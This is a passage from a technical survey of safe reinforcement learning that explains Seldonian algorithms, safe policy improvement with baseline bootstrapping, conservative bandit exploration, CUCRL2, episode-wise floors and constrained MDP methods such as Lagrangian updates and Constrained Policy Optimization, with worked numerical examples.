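where g is positive when the resulting policy behaves unacceptably. The user may impose several such constraints, each with its own δ. Algorithms that satisfy them are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character of Isaac Asimov's, as Thomas explains in an announcement from UMass Amherst.

The main change is that the difficult work moves from the user to the algorithm's designer. Suppose a user wants a robot controlled by a neural network never to hurt anyone. With an ordinary algorithm, the user would have to exclude harmful networks from the search or choose a penalty large enough to deter harm. Both require the user to know how particular networks behave, and few users do. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user only has to say how to recognise harm in a record of behaviour. The designer must build an algorithm that limits that harm whatever the environment turns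 out to be.

Baseline safety is the special case g(π) = J(π_b) − J(π). Thomas and colleagues also tried a version of baseline safety that compares a separate measure of harm instead of the return. In a detailed simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes, the policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and g measured any increase in low blood sugar compared with the current treatment.

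An ordinary algorithm often proposed treatments that worsened low blood sugar, even though its reward penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. Its guarantee is approximate because it relies on the kind of assumption that makes an algorithm semi-safe. Thomas and colleagues stress that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

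### Building a model of the environment

Importance weighting fails on long tasks, but a learner can instead count how often each action led to each next state. If the robot took a ramp 20 times and toppled twice, its best estimate of the risk is 0.1, though the true figure could easily be 0.05 or 0.2. The learner can account for this uncertainty by considering a set Ξ of plausible models. Each model's transition probabilities for action a in state s lie within an error e(s,a) of the estimates, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

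The simplest safety test compares the new policy's worst performance across all plausible models with the baseline's best. This test can reject clear improvements. Suppose the new policy would earn 9 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one, while the baseline would earn 8 and 5. The new policy is better by 1 on either floor, but the test compares 6 with 8 and rejects it. If the uncertainty is large enough, the test would even reject a new policy identical to the baseline.

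*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* instead compares both policies in the same model, and looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [J(π,M) − J(π_b,M)].

The baseline has a gain of zero in every model, so the maximum is never negative. The solution is therefore safe whenever the true environment is in Ξ.

A known Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. This is no longer true when the learner has to guard against several models, as an example from the paper shows:

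| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and matches it in the other. Choosing between the actions at random gains 0.5 over the baseline in both models.

The drawback of this objective is that it is hard to compute. An algorithm can find the model that minimizes the new policy's return one state at a time, by moving as much probability as possible towards the next states with the lowest values. But a change that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's even more. Its effect on the difference depends on how often each policy reaches that state and what each does afterwards, so changes in different states interact. The paper proves that finding the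 worst model for the difference is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The problem becomes tractable if the learner knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline's performance is then the same in every plausible model, so only the new policy's worst return matters. The paper's approximate algorithm assumes the learner has this knowledge. That is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, because most of the data will be about that action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* argues that if the baseline sometimes tries every action, the approximation assumes no error anywhere and so ignores the uncertainty.

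### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) avoids the difficult optimisation. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, where the user chooses N, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action with at least N records, according to the estimated model.

Suppose a junction has four exits, the data contain 200 visits to it, and N is 50.

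| Exit | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 60 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lift | 40 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Courtyard | 20 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The learner keeps the lift and the courtyard at their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 because they have too few records. It gives the other 0.7 to the ramp, which looks better than the corridor. This raises the estimated value of the junction from 6.3 to 7.1. A greedy learner would send every parcel to the lift, whose high estimate comes from only 40 records. The relaxed version may reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not increase it, so it drops the courtyard, and the estimate rises to 7.4. The learner repeats this step in every state, recalculating the values each time, until the policy stops changing.

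With probability at least 1−δ, the policy that SPIBB returns satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max/(1−γ)] × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible value, and Ĵ is performance in the estimated model. The first term bounds the loss that model errors could cause, and the predicted improvement offsets part of it. For a given V_max, the possible loss is proportional to 1/(1−γ), a common measure of how far ahead the agent has to plan. By contrast, the amount of data needed for importance weighting grows exponentially with the length of the task. Earlier guarantees of this kind required N records of every action in every state, but SPIBB needs them only where it changes the policy.

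In practice, users choose a value of N far too small for the guarantee to be useful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* tested the method on a five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95, where the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. One of the thresholds was N = 20. With that threshold, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is 128, so the theorem allows a loss of more than 100 times the largest possible return.

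The case for SPIBB therefore depends on the experiments. They covered 100,000 repetitions, each with a new data set, and measured the average performance of the worst 1 per cent of runs. Even these runs were at least as good as the baseline, with a slight exception when N was low and the data contained only ten trajectories. The relaxed version was safer and usually performed better, although it has no proof. In this comparison, High Confidence Policy Improvement did best with δ = 0.9, which gives up nearly all of its confidence.

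### A safety proof that failed

With a threshold of 50 records, SPIBB can't change the probability of an action recorded 49 times but can freely change that of an action recorded 50 times. Soft-SPIBB, a 2019 successor, instead weights each change in probability by the action's uncertainty and limits the sum in each state to ε. Its designers claimed that this made the algorithm provably safe, and two later works repeated the claim.

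Scholl, Dietrich, Otte and Udluft (2022) found the mistake and explain it in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. The proof assumed that the expected uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the present ones. But suppose an action has 100 records and leads to four states with equal probability, so that each state has about 25 records. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records, so it doubles, while with γ = 0.95 the assumption allows it to grow by only about 5 per cent.

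In general, n equally likely outcomes multiply the uncertainty by at least √n, so two outcomes are enough to violate the assumption for any discount factor γ above 0.71. To see how common this problem is, Scholl and colleagues also checked a standard set of randomly generated environments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and data that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

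They repaired the guarantee by making the algorithm meet the condition in Soft-SPIBB's other theorem, which also requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state. The learner must now judge this from the returns that followed each action in the records, not from its estimated model, because the proof's statistical bound applies to averages of independent returns. The permitted loss becomes εG_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible return.

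The proof uses the performance difference lemma, but the learner has only estimates of the baseline's advantages. The added condition ensures that the estimated total is not negative, and the limit on weighted changes keeps the error below εG_max in each state. Since discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), the total error is below εG_max/(1−γ).

Scholl and colleagues then measured how much data the repaired algorithm needs. In their test problem, Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. The problem has 25 positions and five actions, and γ is 0.95. The baseline earned 29.5, and the best possible policy earns 43.1. They set ε to 0.01, which allows a loss of 8 and so guarantees at least 21.5. This is a weak guarantee, since choosing actions at random earns 20.7.

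Even so, it leaves the learner very little freedom. The uncertainty about an action with n records is √((2/n) ln(2|S||A|/δ)). A million recorded steps, spread evenly, would give 8,000 records for each action in each position. With δ = 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.05, and the learner can move only 10 per cent of the probability from one action to another. To switch completely from one action to the other, it would need about 810,000 records of each.

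These are the average returns over the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs:

| Recorded steps | Repaired algorithm | With a variance-based bound | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The variance-based bound uses the observed spread of the returns and needs less data when that spread is small. DUIPI, an older method, estimates the variance of each action's value and assumes a normal distribution. With a million steps, its lower bound was 37.6, very close to its actual results, but its guarantee depends on that assumption and several approximations. No method's results fell below its lower bound in any run, which suggests the bounds are looser than necessary.

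Scholl and colleagues left the original SPIBB out of this test because it would need 1,832,114 records for each action in each position to achieve the same permitted loss. But their formula gives about 2.07 million for δ = 0.05.

### Getting more from the same data

SPIBB's large data requirement comes mainly from the term 2^|S|, which allows for any action leading to any state. Its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove the term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot arrived in state 1 and, if not, whether it arrived in state 2. This replaces one complicated distribution with several simple probabilities to estimate. The questions appear only in the proof, and the algorithm does not change.

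The number of records now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. For V_max = 1, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds for each action in each state:

| States | Original bound | Yes-or-no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

At 100 states, the threshold falls by a factor of 4.8, not the factor of 10 that Wienhöft and colleagues report. Calculating the uncertainty of each yes-or-no answer more exactly lowers the threshold further, but they concede that even small problems still need more than 10 million records per action, which is infeasible.

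They therefore tested the idea at practical thresholds. They chose N for the original SPIBB, calculated the loss it permits, and found the smaller N that permits the same loss under the new bounds. On the five-by-five grid, the policy trained with the smaller N began to improve with about half as much data. Ordinary learning from the estimated model was unreliable on all three test problems, and its worst runs fell well below the baseline for several dataset sizes.

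Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, further reduce the data needed by using knowledge the user already has. If all the ramps in a building have the same surface, the risk of slipping is the same on each of them. Fifty ramps with four records each then provide 200 records for estimating one probability. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

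Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal. If the best possible outcome of one action is worse than the worst possible outcome of another, the learner can ignore the first action before looking at any data. Each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some of the five test problems, and combining them worked best on the one problem where both applied. A more exact way of finding useless actions was too slow to be practical, as one program took six hours to establish that it couldn't remove a single action and another was still running after twelve hours.

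Pooling also concentrates risk, because one unlucky estimate affects every ramp. On three of the problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses, and pooling still reduced the data needed. All the losses were within the permitted limits, but those limits were very loose: 41 for the 20-round game with N = 200, and 2,895 for a simulated taxi.

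*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines SPIBB-style improvement with shields that block unsafe actions. It still describes the data required for each action in each state as "substantial".

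## Can an agent stay above a baseline while it explores?

A learner that works from records cannot find out much about actions the baseline rarely took. An online learner can try them, but some will turn out worse than the baseline. If the learner had to prove that every policy was at least as good as the baseline before using it, it might never try anything new. Most researchers therefore apply the floor to the total reward so far. The learner can then follow the baseline until its total is far enough above the floor to allow for losses from exploration. Rewards are undiscounted in this section, so J is the mean reward of a single action or the expected total reward of an episode.

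### Saving reward to spend on exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this idea in a multi-armed bandit, a problem without states in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. If b is the baseline action and a_i is the action in round i, the company needs

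J(a₁) + J(a₂) + … + J(a_t) ≥ (1−α) × t × J(b) for every t,

with probability at least 1−δ. Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk.

The exploration budget is the left-hand side minus the right. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget, and each trial that earns nothing removes 0.45, so it takes nine baseline plays to offset one such trial. After 1,000 baseline plays the budget is 50, so the company could earn nothing for 111 rounds in a row without breaking its rule. A cumulative floor allows longer dips the longer the learner has followed the baseline.

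The learner doesn't know a new action's reward, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible values for each action. It picks the action with the highest upper limit, as the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) method does, and adds up the lower limits for that action and all past plays. If the total meets the floor, it plays the action, and otherwise it plays the baseline.

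In the simulations of Conservative UCB, the baseline earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With the tighter of the two confidence intervals and 10,000 rounds, the learner needs about 48 typical trials of the best action before the lower limit on that action's reward rises above zero. Until then, each trial uses up the surplus from nine baseline plays, even though the action is better than the baseline. Once the limit rises, the algorithm applies the new value to past trials too, and the budget recovers. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB. Another method, which enforces the floor only in the final round, had lower regret but broke the floor early.

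### How much the floor costs

Wu and colleagues compared their algorithm with a simpler one, BudgetFirst, which does all its saving at the start. Suppose an ordinary learner's regret after t rounds is at most 2√t. It could then lose up to 200 over 10,000 rounds, so BudgetFirst plays the baseline 200/0.05 = 4,000 times before it tries anything else.

This is far more than it needs, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. Let Δ be the gap between the best action and the baseline, and let the slack ζ = αJ(b) be the loss per round that the floor tolerates. The floor is then Δ + ζ below the best action's reward in each round, so after t rounds of ordinary learning the total can be below the floor by at most

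2√t − (Δ + ζ)t.

The square root grows more slowly than t, so this shortfall peaks and then shrinks. With Δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, it peaks at 6.7 after 44 rounds. About 133 baseline plays are enough to offset it, no matter how long the run lasts, and they add only 13 to the regret.

In general, if ordinary learning has regret C√t, the floor adds regret of order C²Δ/(ζ(ζ+Δ)). If the baseline is already optimal, Δ is zero and the floor adds no regret. Halving the slack ζ in the example multiplies the added regret by 2.4.

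Yang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this regret. A learner that plays the baseline often enough to save the necessary reward incurs the regret directly, and one that plays it less often doesn't save enough reward to explore as much as learning requires. Their proof converts any lower bound on the regret of ordinary learning into one for learning above a floor, and it gave the first such bounds for problems with states. The improved version of BudgetFirst requires Δ in advance, but a second algorithm, which uses lower limits as Conservative UCB does, achieves the same order of regret without it.

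If actions share features, trying one also gives information about the others. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) assume that the expected reward is a linear function of known features, such as those of an advertisement and its viewer. They prove that the total reward lost by respecting the floor then stays constant as the number of rounds grows.

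According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), their algorithm can still play the baseline for a very long time before it explores. One remedy is to look for another safe action before falling back on the baseline, and another is to check the floor only at certain rounds. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) describes a version of the second remedy in which the learner may explore as long as playing the baseline until the next checkpoint would restore the floor. If the checkpoints are 1,000 rounds apart, the company in the example could earn nothing for its first 100 rounds and play the baseline for the other 900. It would learn sooner, but its total earnings would fall below the floor between checkpoints.

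### Why states make this harder

In a bandit, a learner that returns to the baseline earns the baseline's reward again on the next step. In a problem with states, exploration may have taken the agent somewhere the baseline would never have gone. Suppose a robot's baseline policy earns 0.5 per step, and one exploratory move takes the robot into a basement. The baseline policy then needs 20 steps to get it out, and the robot earns nothing on any of the 21 steps. With α = 0.1, the robot must average at least 0.45 per step, so it falls 21 × 0.45 = 9.45 short. Each ordinary baseline step earns 0.05 more than required, so the robot needs 189 of them to offset the shortfall, compared with nine for a single unrewarded step in a bandit.

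Garcelon and colleagues considered four ways to extend the floor to such problems. Each requires some measure of the learner's reward to be at least 1−α times the same measure for the baseline.

| What the rule compares | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward of each policy used | Rejected | It can be far from what the policy earns in a limited time |
| Reward actually received | Rejected | Even an optimal policy can be unlucky |
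| Expected reward, averaged over every way the learning could have gone | Rejected | The learner sees only one run and can't estimate this average reliably |
| Expected reward of the policies actually used, in the order used | Accepted | The learner can bound it from its own data |

A policy can have a high long-run average reward despite a poor start. If it earns nothing for 1,000 steps and 1 per step after that, its long-run average is 1, so a learner could run it for 500 steps, earn nothing and still pass a safety test based on that average.

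A rule about received reward could allow for bad luck, but Garcelon and colleagues object that the allowance would have to grow with the square root of time. This objection is weakened by the fact that the floor already permits a loss that grows in proportion to time. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the permitted loss is 0.05t, which exceeds √t after 400 steps. In some bandits, the rule needs no allowance. If the baseline gives a fixed reward and no reward is negative, the learner can follow the baseline until its total reward would stay above the floor even if the next reward were zero. Wu and colleagues use this approach when an adversary chooses the rewards, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also sets its floor on received reward.

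To estimate the full expectation, the learner would have to simulate its whole learning process many times in an estimated model, and the error would grow with the length of the run. The accepted rule avoids this by treating the sequence of policies as fixed, so it averages over the environment's randomness but not over the other policies the learner might have chosen.

### CUCRL2

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, divides its run into phases and uses one policy in each. At the start of a phase it follows these steps:

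1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from all its data, including data from the baseline, and forms a set of plausible models.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of these models, called the optimistic policy.
3. It computes the lowest long-run average that this policy could have in any of the models.
4. It adds up the guaranteed rewards of all past policies and of the optimistic policy over the new phase.
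5. It runs the optimistic policy if the total meets the floor, and the baseline otherwise.

The first two steps come from UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm, and the rest enforce the floor. Step 4 has to allow for the state in which each phase starts. A policy with long-run average g earns at least gT − w in expectation over T steps, where w is the most that the starting state can matter. For phases of lengths T₁, T₂, … that add up to T, the test is therefore

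(g₁T₁ − w₁) + (g₂T₂ − w₂) + … ≥ (1−α)(g_bT + w_b).

The subtraction also applies to the baseline, so following it doesn't always increase the budget. In Garcelon and colleagues' main experiment, g_b was 0.565 and w_b was 0.651. With α = 0.1, a baseline phase of fewer than 12 steps adds nothing to the guaranteed surplus.

The test also requires a limit on how long the new phase could last. UCRL2 ends a phase when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which could take a long time. CUCRL2 also ends a phase once it is one step longer than the previous one.

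The guarantee has two main assumptions. The first is that the learner knows g_b and w_b, which is reasonable if a company has used the baseline for years. The second is that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible accidents, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that can fall down a staircase and be unable to climb back up.

Under these assumptions, CUCRL2 meets the floor at every step with high probability, and its regret grows with √T, as UCRL2's does. The number of baseline steps may also grow with √T, whereas in bandits it grows at most logarithmically. CUCRL2 needs lower limits for bad policies as well as good ones, so its regret bound depends on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another, while UCRL2's depends only on the time the fastest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this dependence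 on slower policies is avoidable. It largely disappears when the agent returns to the same starting state after a fixed number of steps, since an exploratory episode then can't affect the next one. In that case, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a problem in which a manager orders stock each month for a warehouse with room for six items. The best policy earns 0.603 per step. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between it and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It met the floor throughout the first 15,000 steps at every value of α tested, while UCRL2 often fell below it, especially when α was small. The theoretical bounds are much too loose to predict these results. With seven stock levels, seven order sizes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one term in the bound on the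 number of baseline steps is over 30 million. In these tests, the researchers also re-evaluated past policies with newer data, which gives a better estimate of the budget but isn't covered by their regret proof.

Azize and Gaizi applied the same kind of floor to a learner that has no model and judges policies by reweighting past trajectories. On the inventory problem, the learner could choose only linear policies, which suit the task badly. It did worse than the baseline for the whole run without a floor, but stayed close to the baseline with one. A floor can therefore limit how far performance drops even when the learner cannot find a better policy.

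All these results concern a fixed baseline and a cumulative test, so they don't show that an agent can explore while improving monotonically. CUCRL2 violates monotonic improvement whenever it returns to the baseline after running something better. Past surpluses also can't make up for a worse policy under a rule that compares each policy only with the one before. Cohen and colleagues' method explores under a stricter rule by running several different policies at once, each of which has passed a statistical test against the initial or previous policy. The more varied data make it easier to test policies unlike the current one, but the method can explore only with policies that have already passed.

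### A floor under every episode

Like regret, a cumulative floor lets good periods make up for bad ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require every policy to meet the floor:

Pr[J(π_k) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ for every episode k] ≥ 1 − δ.

This is baseline safety with one failure probability for the whole run. The learner can no longer use extra reward from one episode to make up for a shortfall in another, so it has to limit its exploration within each episode.

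The StepMix algorithm follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. It calculates a lower limit on the return for each possible switching point and looks for the earliest one whose limit meets the floor. Suppose episodes have three steps and the floor is 2.2.

| Baseline steps before the switch | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.25 |
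| 1 | 2.10 |
| 0 | 1.70 |

Switching after two steps is safe, but switching after one may not be. The two resulting policies differ only in the second step, so StepMix mixes them there. It follows the optimistic policy in that step with probability one third and the baseline otherwise, which lowers the guaranteed return to exactly 2.2. If there are too few data for even the baseline's lower limit to reach the floor, StepMix runs the baseline to collect more.

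A simpler algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random between the two complete policies before each episode. In this example it would run the optimistic policy in one episode out of six, although that policy's guaranteed return is only 1.7. The average return over the random choice meets the floor, but the policy run in a given episode may fall below it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix.

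Both algorithms assume finite numbers of states and actions, a fixed starting state and a floor strictly below the baseline's performance. The analysis also assumes known rewards, though Li and colleagues say this assumption is easy to relax. The user must supply either a safe baseline or enough recorded data to learn one. The number of recorded trajectories needed is proportional to 1/ζ², so halving the slack ζ requires four times as many.

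For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, StepMix's regret is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ(1/ζ² + S/ζ),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the best possible for ordinary learning, and the others don't grow with the number of episodes. Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the cumulative floor also applies here, because any learner that meets the floor in every episode meets it in total. That bound is

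√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/(ζ(ζ+Δ)).

Li and colleagues describe the remaining difference as a small constant factor, but that factor depends on the slack. With Δ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.1, the 1/ζ² term is 6 times as large as the corresponding term in the lower bound, and with ζ = 0.01 it is 51 times as large. At zero slack, the upper bound is infinite. So a floor under every episode doesn't slow learning much in the long run, but it may slow it considerably early on if the slack is small.

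In a random environment with five states, five actions and three-step episodes, StepMix and EpsMix reached the optimal policy without falling below the floor in any setting. An unconstrained learner fell below it in early episodes. Li and colleagues also compared their algorithms with two designed for cost limits, DOPE and OptPess-LP, using one minus the reward as the cost. DOPE stopped using the baseline policy sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped using it.

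### Recent results for bandits

Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced stronger guarantees, but mostly for problems without states. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies the floor in every round to many related tasks. The learner explores by blending the baseline action with a small random one, (1−ρ)x_b + ρz, where ρ is limited so that the blend is provably safe. The learner then pools data from all the tasks to learn the few features they share. The analysis assumes that actions are independent Gaussian vectors, which Lin and Moothedath concede is restrictive once the learner starts choosing actions by their estimated reward. Blending doesn't extend directly to problems with states, because even a small change to an action can lead to a different state and affect everything that follows.

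*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits the total shortfall against the baseline instead of allowing a fixed percentage. In each round, its algorithm, DUET, chooses a combination of components, such as the road segments that make up a route, and observes the loss on each one. DUET's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. By comparison, a 10 per cent allowance on a baseline reward of 0.5 permits a shortfall of 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. DUET starts by giving equal weight to the baseline and a learning algorithm. It increases the learner's weight when the data show a large enough advantage over the baseline, and restarts more cautiously when the learner's regret is too high.

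DUET's guarantee requires the baseline to use every component some of the time, so that following it also provides information about the alternatives. A baseline that alternates between segments 1 and 2 and segments 2 and 3 would qualify, even though it never combines 1 and 3. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, a logarithmic limit can force the learner to lose almost as much as if it had never learned. They build on a 2025 method by Müller and colleagues, which keeps the shortfall constant but requires the baseline to use every complete action and the learner to know the number of rounds in advance. Unlike Wu and colleagues' guarantee, these two apply to the average over possible runs, so an individual run may fall further behind.

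DUET could handle a robot that knows the map, always moves as intended and starts every trip from the same place, because each route would then count as a single action. It doesn't cover uncertain movements or trips that start where the last one ended. For those problems, the proven options are still CUCRL2 and, if the robot returns to the start after each trip, the episodic algorithms of Yang, Li and their colleagues.

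## How is a learner kept inside an allowed set of policies?

A floor on return generally can't replace a limit on cost. The standard model for learning under such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Eitan Altman set out its theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In this section, J and J_C are the unnormalised expected discounted totals of reward and cost.

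### Putting a price on cost

In a CMDP with a single cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If the problem is small and the designer knows its transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy. The unknowns are the quantities x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Return and cost are then weighted sums, Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) and Σ x(s,a)c(s,a). The program must also make sure that some policy could produce these visits, so it requires, for every state s′,

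Σ_a x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} x(s,a)p(s′|s,a),

where μ(s′) is the chance of starting in s′. In each state, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to x(s,a).

Linear programming becomes impractical when there are very many states. Many deep learning methods use the Lagrangian instead, which charges a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost above the limit and gives the same credit for each unit below it:

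L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d].

Suppose a learner can use policy A, policy B or a mixture of the two, and the limit is 5.

| | Return | Cost | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 2/3 | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Policy B | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Even mixture | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Policy A breaks the limit, and policy B uses less than half of it. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of exactly 5, which is the best it can do within the limit. The right multiplier is 2/3, which is also how much the expected return would rise if the limit went from 5 to 6, because the agent could then use A two thirds of the time.

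The learner prefers A at any penalty below 2/3 and B at any penalty above it. A designer who fixes the penalty will therefore almost certainly get a learner that either breaks the limit or is too cautious. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred costs outside a narrower region. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

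Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + β[J_C(π_k) − d]),

where β is a step size. With β = 0.1 and a starting price of 0, a learner that always chooses the better of A and B uses A three times while the price climbs to 0.9. It then switches to B, the price falls to 0.6, and it returns to A. From then on it alternates between them. Its average cost over the run approaches 5, but every second policy costs 8. A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to swing around the limit instead of jumping across it.

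Achiam and colleagues point out that this method guarantees an allowed policy only at convergence. A high starting penalty can prevent early violations, but it may sacrifice a lot of reward, and the learner may still find a new way to violate the constraints after the penalty has come down.

### What a limit on expected cost promises

If every episode under policy A costs 8, even the correct mixture exceeds the limit in half of all episodes, because the constraint only requires the average cost over many episodes to be at most 5. That may be enough if the cost is wear on a motor, since light days offset heavy ones. But if the cost is a patient's exposure to a drug and anything above 5 is toxic, the same policy gives half of the patients a toxic exposure. A limit of 5 on every episode would leave only policy B, and the return would fall from 8 to 6.

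Discounting also hides harm that happens late. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, so about 150 such collisions count as much as one at the start. Discounting makes sense for a reward that is worth less when it comes late, but a robot that hits a person does the same harm at any step.

### A trust region with a cost limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy near the limit, not just the last. It relies on the fact that the trust-region bound on changes in return applies equally to changes in cost. If 𝔸_C is the average cost advantage of a new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits, the new policy's cost is approximately

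J_C(π_k) + 𝔸_C/(1−γ),

and the error is small when the two policies are close.

With a suitable penalty for the distance between the policies, the learner could guarantee both that its return never falls and that its cost never exceeds the limit, provided that its first policy is feasible. It would then satisfy two definitions of safety at once. But CPO, like TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed radius η so that it can take larger steps. It maximises the policy advantage 𝔸 subject to

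J_C(π_k) + 𝔸_C/(1−γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ η.

This problem is still too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so CPO treats return and cost as linear functions of the parameters. Suppose there are two parameters, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, and the cost limit is 5. The return increases fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the cost increases fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), each by 1 per unit.

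| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | +0.8 | 0 |
| 7 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1 |

When the current policy has a cost of 4, the ordinary trust-region step stays within the limit of 5, so the learner takes it. At a cost of 5, the learner has to step in a different direction and give up a fifth of the gain. At a cost of 7, no step inside the trust region brings the cost back to 5, so the learner takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as fast as possible. This step ignores the return, so it can violate monotonic improvement.

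After choosing a direction, CPO shortens the step if necessary until the estimates for the new policy are within both limits. It also uses a multiplier internally to weight cost, but it calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy as it does in the Lagrangian method.

Except after a recovery step, the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2η) × γG_C/(1−γ)²,

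where G_C is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The permitted overshoot has the same form as the cap on TRPO's loss of return, so it is just as loose. With η = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and G_C = 1, the radius would have to be about two million times smaller to bring the overshoot down to 1.

Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. They add to the actual cost the probability, according to a learned model, that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This also gives the learner a warning before anything has gone wrong. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the trust region by changing how the method measures the distance between policies. They report competitive returns and fewer violations than earlier methods.

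### From a total to a rule for each step

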